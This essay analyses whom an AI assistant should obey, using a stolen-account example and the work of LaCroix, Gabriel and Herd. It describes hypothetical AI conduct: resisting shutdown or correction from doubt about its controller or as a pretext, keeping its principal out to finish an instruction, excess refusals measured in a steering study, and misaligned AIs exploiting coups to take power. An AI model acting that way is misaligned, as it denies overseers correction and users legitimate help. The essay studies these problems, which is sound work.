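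This still leaves the question of whose claim matters. LaCroix divides the people concerned into shareholders, who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, and stakeholders, whom it affects. Taken literally, this makes Mallory a shareholder on Tuesday, because he uses the assistant and profits from it, and Alice a stakeholder, because he robs her with it. LaCroix obviously didn't have thieves in mind, but his categories describe what people do with a system. Mallory does much the same with it as Alice did the day before, so something other than these categories has to explain why his claim doesn't count.

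The relative answer must also specify a time and a range of circumstances. "Aligned with Alice" could mean that the assistant is serving her now, or that it would keep serving her if someone else took control of its inputs. The obedient assistant meets only the first condition. LaCroix's question, whether a system is aligned *enough*, for whom and at what cost, allows for this distinction, and a buyer would be wise to ask for an assistant that also meets the second condition.

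He would leave the choice among principals to institutions, which can consult people and let them challenge decisions. This suits one of his main examples, a predictive policing system that serves a police force, possibly at the expense of the neighbourhoods the force patrols. Alice's case is simpler in one way, because the law has already settled whose account it is, but nothing conveys that information to the assistant when Mallory logs in.

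### Does the controller have a right to give orders?

The remaining answer is that the assistant is aligned if it serves a controller who has a right to control it. This gives the verdicts most people would expect in all three cases. Mallory has no right to the account, whether or not the assistant knows this, while Bob has a right to his because he bought it. An assistant that cares whose orders it follows may be excused for obeying Mallory if the stolen account looks normal, but not if it knows Mallory has no right to it.

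The philosopher Iason Gabriel has written about where such a right might come from. In Daniel Bashir's summary, Gabriel splits value alignment into a technical problem, how to align a system, and a normative one, what or whose values to align it with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes AI that follows instructions from AI that follows people's intentions, preferences, interests or values. Having the AI learn from people's behaviour doesn't avoid the normative question. Somebody must still decide whom it should learn from, as a reader's notes on the paper point out.

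Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements. LaCroix connects later work by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling with the idea that a system may count as aligned if the people concerned accept the procedure for setting its goals, even if they disagree about the goals. LaCroix replies that agreement on a procedure doesn't make the goals accurate or let anyone see what the system is doing, and that people with more power and expertise will influence the procedure more. These objections matter for an AI that serves a whole society. But hardly anyone would defend a procedure that gave Alice's account to Mallory, so in that case the principle is easy to agree on but hard to apply.

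Coups show that a right to give orders has limits. Mallory never had any right to Alice's account, but a president who tells AI-controlled forces to close parliament may be their lawful commander. Checking his identity and title would reveal nothing wrong, but his office doesn't entitle him to give that order. An assistant that follows the legitimacy view therefore has to judge both who is speaking and what that person may command. It would have to do the same if the head of a company tried to sell the business without the board's approval.

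*AI Agents and the Law* proposes that an agent be loyal to its principal "except when the actions violate the law". This rule works while the law is independent of the person giving orders. But a successful usurper can rewrite the law, so an AI that helped with the takeover may later have a lawful controller. An AI that obeys only lawful controllers therefore has to apply the law as it stood before the takeover, and to refuse before the takeover succeeds, since refusing afterwards may be too late.

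One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* expects that using AIs to seize power would make it much easier for misaligned AIs to take power for themselves, because the usurper has to trust the AIs and can't easily use humans to control them at the same time. An AI that passes every test of obedience before the coup may still be misaligned and waiting for this opportunity.

### When the agent judges its controller

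The answers "no" and "it depends on the controller's right" face the opposite of the triviality objection. An agent that won't serve just anyone has to decide whether the person giving orders is its principal, and if it decides wrongly, it has a reason to refuse its true principal's corrections.

Suppose Alice comes home from hospital with a hoarse voice and a new phone. Her assistant has started paying invoices twice, so she tells it to stop and let an engineer examine it. The assistant doesn't recognize the voice or the phone, and a thief would give the same order to make it stop protecting Alice's money and let a stranger alter its software. An assistant that cares more about serving only Alice may therefore resist her more firmly.

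The problem gets worse if the assistant's idea of legitimacy is mistaken. Alice could show her passport and still fail to persuade an assistant that believes she cheated her sister out of the business. An AI with some other reason to avoid being switched off could also use doubts about the controller as a pretext, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether those doubts were honest.

An assistant can't reliably identify its rightful principal by how legitimate its controller appears. In discussing AI systems that exercise authority, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties people's acceptance of authority to whether it appears reasoned, authored and answerable. An assistant could adapt this into a test of its controller by checking whether orders come with reasons, from an identifiable person whom someone else can hold to account. But a careful usurper can supply reasons and a name,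 and Alice may not have time to give either when she orders an emergency stop.

Removing the agent's judgement altogether is difficult. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a rulebook for a purely "subordinate agent", based on Aristotle's remarks about natural slaves. The agent has no goals of its own and must accept the user as the source of practical judgement. But another article of the rulebook refers to obedience to "lawful and reasoned commands", so someone has to decide which commands qualify. If the agent decides, it is judging its controller. If the user decides, the condition excludes nobody, because an attacker like Mallory will call his own commands lawful.

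Anthropic's rule that Claude should become passive when someone has taken over its principal hierarchy is one compromise. An agent that followed this rule and wrongly doubted Alice would still let her correct it.

### Training an AI to follow instructions

Developers may end up building something like the Monday-and-Tuesday assistant because it is the easiest thing to build. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd predicts that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will have the central goal of following instructions. He compares it to a good employee, who does what the boss meant and checks before doing anything drastic. Herd argues that people could then work out what they want as they go along, and use the AI's help to fix its own flaws.

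In this scheme, the AI follows a person's short-term intent. Commenting on *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Herd agrees that aligning an AI with somebody's long-term intentions makes little sense, since people don't have many. Following short-term intent keeps the target simple, but it also removes a protection that could have helped Alice. An assistant guided by her lasting wishes might notice that emptying her account defeats all of them, while one guided by the present intent of whoever is speaking has no reason to look back to Monday.

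A year later, Seth Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, examined what might go wrong even if the training works. One problem is which instruction the AI should value. If it cares most about completing the last one, it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its orders. Suppose Mallory orders a transfer at nine o'clock and Alice regains control at five past. The assistant would then try to keep Alice out until it had finished robbing her. Herd's tentative repair is to give the AI a ranking:

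1. shut down if the principal says so;
2. stay open to the principal's future instructions;
3. carry out the latest instruction.

Herd calls this uncomfortably like "a clumsy hack", though one that developers might well try. It would help Alice at five past nine, but unless the assistant can tell her from Mallory, it would have helped Mallory in the same way at nine. Every line of the ranking refers to the principal, and Herd's open problems include how to identify and authenticate that person, and how to replace them if they die or someone compromises them. He has no good solutions and doubts that this will stop anyone. Harms's proposal, which Herd thinks is probably a better target, has the same problem.

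Training harder for obedience may make the problem worse. Herd expects that a model trained above all to follow instructions will also follow unauthorised users more readily. Developers can train it to refuse such users, but the AI then has two goals that may conflict, and an AI that remembers its own conclusions may settle the conflict in a way nobody predicted. A reader of the post thought that obedience with a list of exceptions would never be enough, and that the AI would have to weigh how each request affects other people. An assistant that did this might refuse to drain Alice's account for Mallory without working out who he was, since draining an account harms its owner whoever gives the order. But it might also refuse Alice if she wanted to give all her money away.

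Even if a perfectly obedient AI never met an impostor, its rightful controller might be foolish or malicious. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) lists a "bad principal problem" among the ways alignment work could backfire. Herd remarks that he wouldn't want to be a designated principal because it would make him a target. Defining the principal by identity gives criminals a reason to threaten or replace Alice, though if the principal is defined by channel, they can steal her account instead.

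### Accepting impostors or refusing Alice

An assistant that checks who is giving orders can err by accepting an impostor (a false acceptance) or by refusing its true principal (a false rejection). With the same evidence, a stricter check reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

The figures in this example are invented. An assistant receives 10,000 orders, 9,900 from Alice and 100 from impostors, and its designer can choose how strict the check is. The designer's best choice depends on what the orders are for:

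- If they are payments, obeying an impostor costs 1,000 pounds, and refusing Alice costs 10 pounds in delay.
- If they are orders to stop, obeying an impostor costs 10 pounds in lost work, and refusing Alice costs 1,000 pounds, because the assistant carries on with a mistake.
- If they are orders to retrain the assistant or hand it to someone else, either error costs 1,000 pounds.

| Check | Impostors accepted | Alice refused | Loss on payments | Loss on orders to stop | Loss on orders to retrain or hand over |
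|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | £100,000 | £1,000 | £100,000 |
| Loose | 50 | 10 | £50,100 | £10,500 | £60,000 |
| Medium | 10 | 200 | £12,000 | £200,100 | £210,000 |
| Strict | 1 | 1,000 | £11,000 | £1,000,010 | £1,001,000 |

A designer shouldn't use one standard for checking who gave an order. A strict check is best for payments, while no check is best for orders to stop, as with a factory's emergency stop. Much of the worry about an agent that refuses correction disappears if anyone can stop it.

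Orders to retrain the assistant or hand it over are the hard case, and they matter most to the question of who the principal is. Even the best of these settings, the loose check, lets half of the impostors take control. Alice needs to give such an order when she sells the business to Bob, but a robber would force her to say the same thing: "From now on, obey him." Adjusting the strictness can't solve this, so the designer needs better evidence, such as confirmation from Alice's lawyer, or enough delay for her to object if the order wasn't hers.

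Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, measured a similar trade-off, although their model had to refuse harmful requests regardless of who sent them. They trained small add-ons for language models on stories and advice that illustrated Claude's constitution, then subtracted the effect of add-ons trained on a handbook about careful work. A developer can adjust the strength of the result while the model is in use. With it, a model with about four billion parameters resisted attacks spread over several messages about 30 percentage points more often, but also refused 10 to 18 points more of the harmless requests in two tests of excessive refusal.

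By contrast, the add-ons trained only on careful work made the model refuse fewer harmless requests but also made it easier to attack. This fits Herd's worry that training for diligence and obedience also helps attackers, though it is only one result on small models, and the handbook wasn't meant to teach obedience to particular people.

Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a company could strengthen its defences during a suspicious session without ending it. After an unusual login, Alice's assistant could likewise allow small payments but hold large ones. The reader who wanted the AI to weigh the effects of requests on other people also suggested letting it report a worrying request to the company that hosts it, instead of simply complying or refusing, and Herd agreed. The company may have other evidence about the caller. But it would then need its own way to recognise Alice, and somebody would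 have to decide who may change the assistant's settings, since Mallory's first order could be to turn the checks off.
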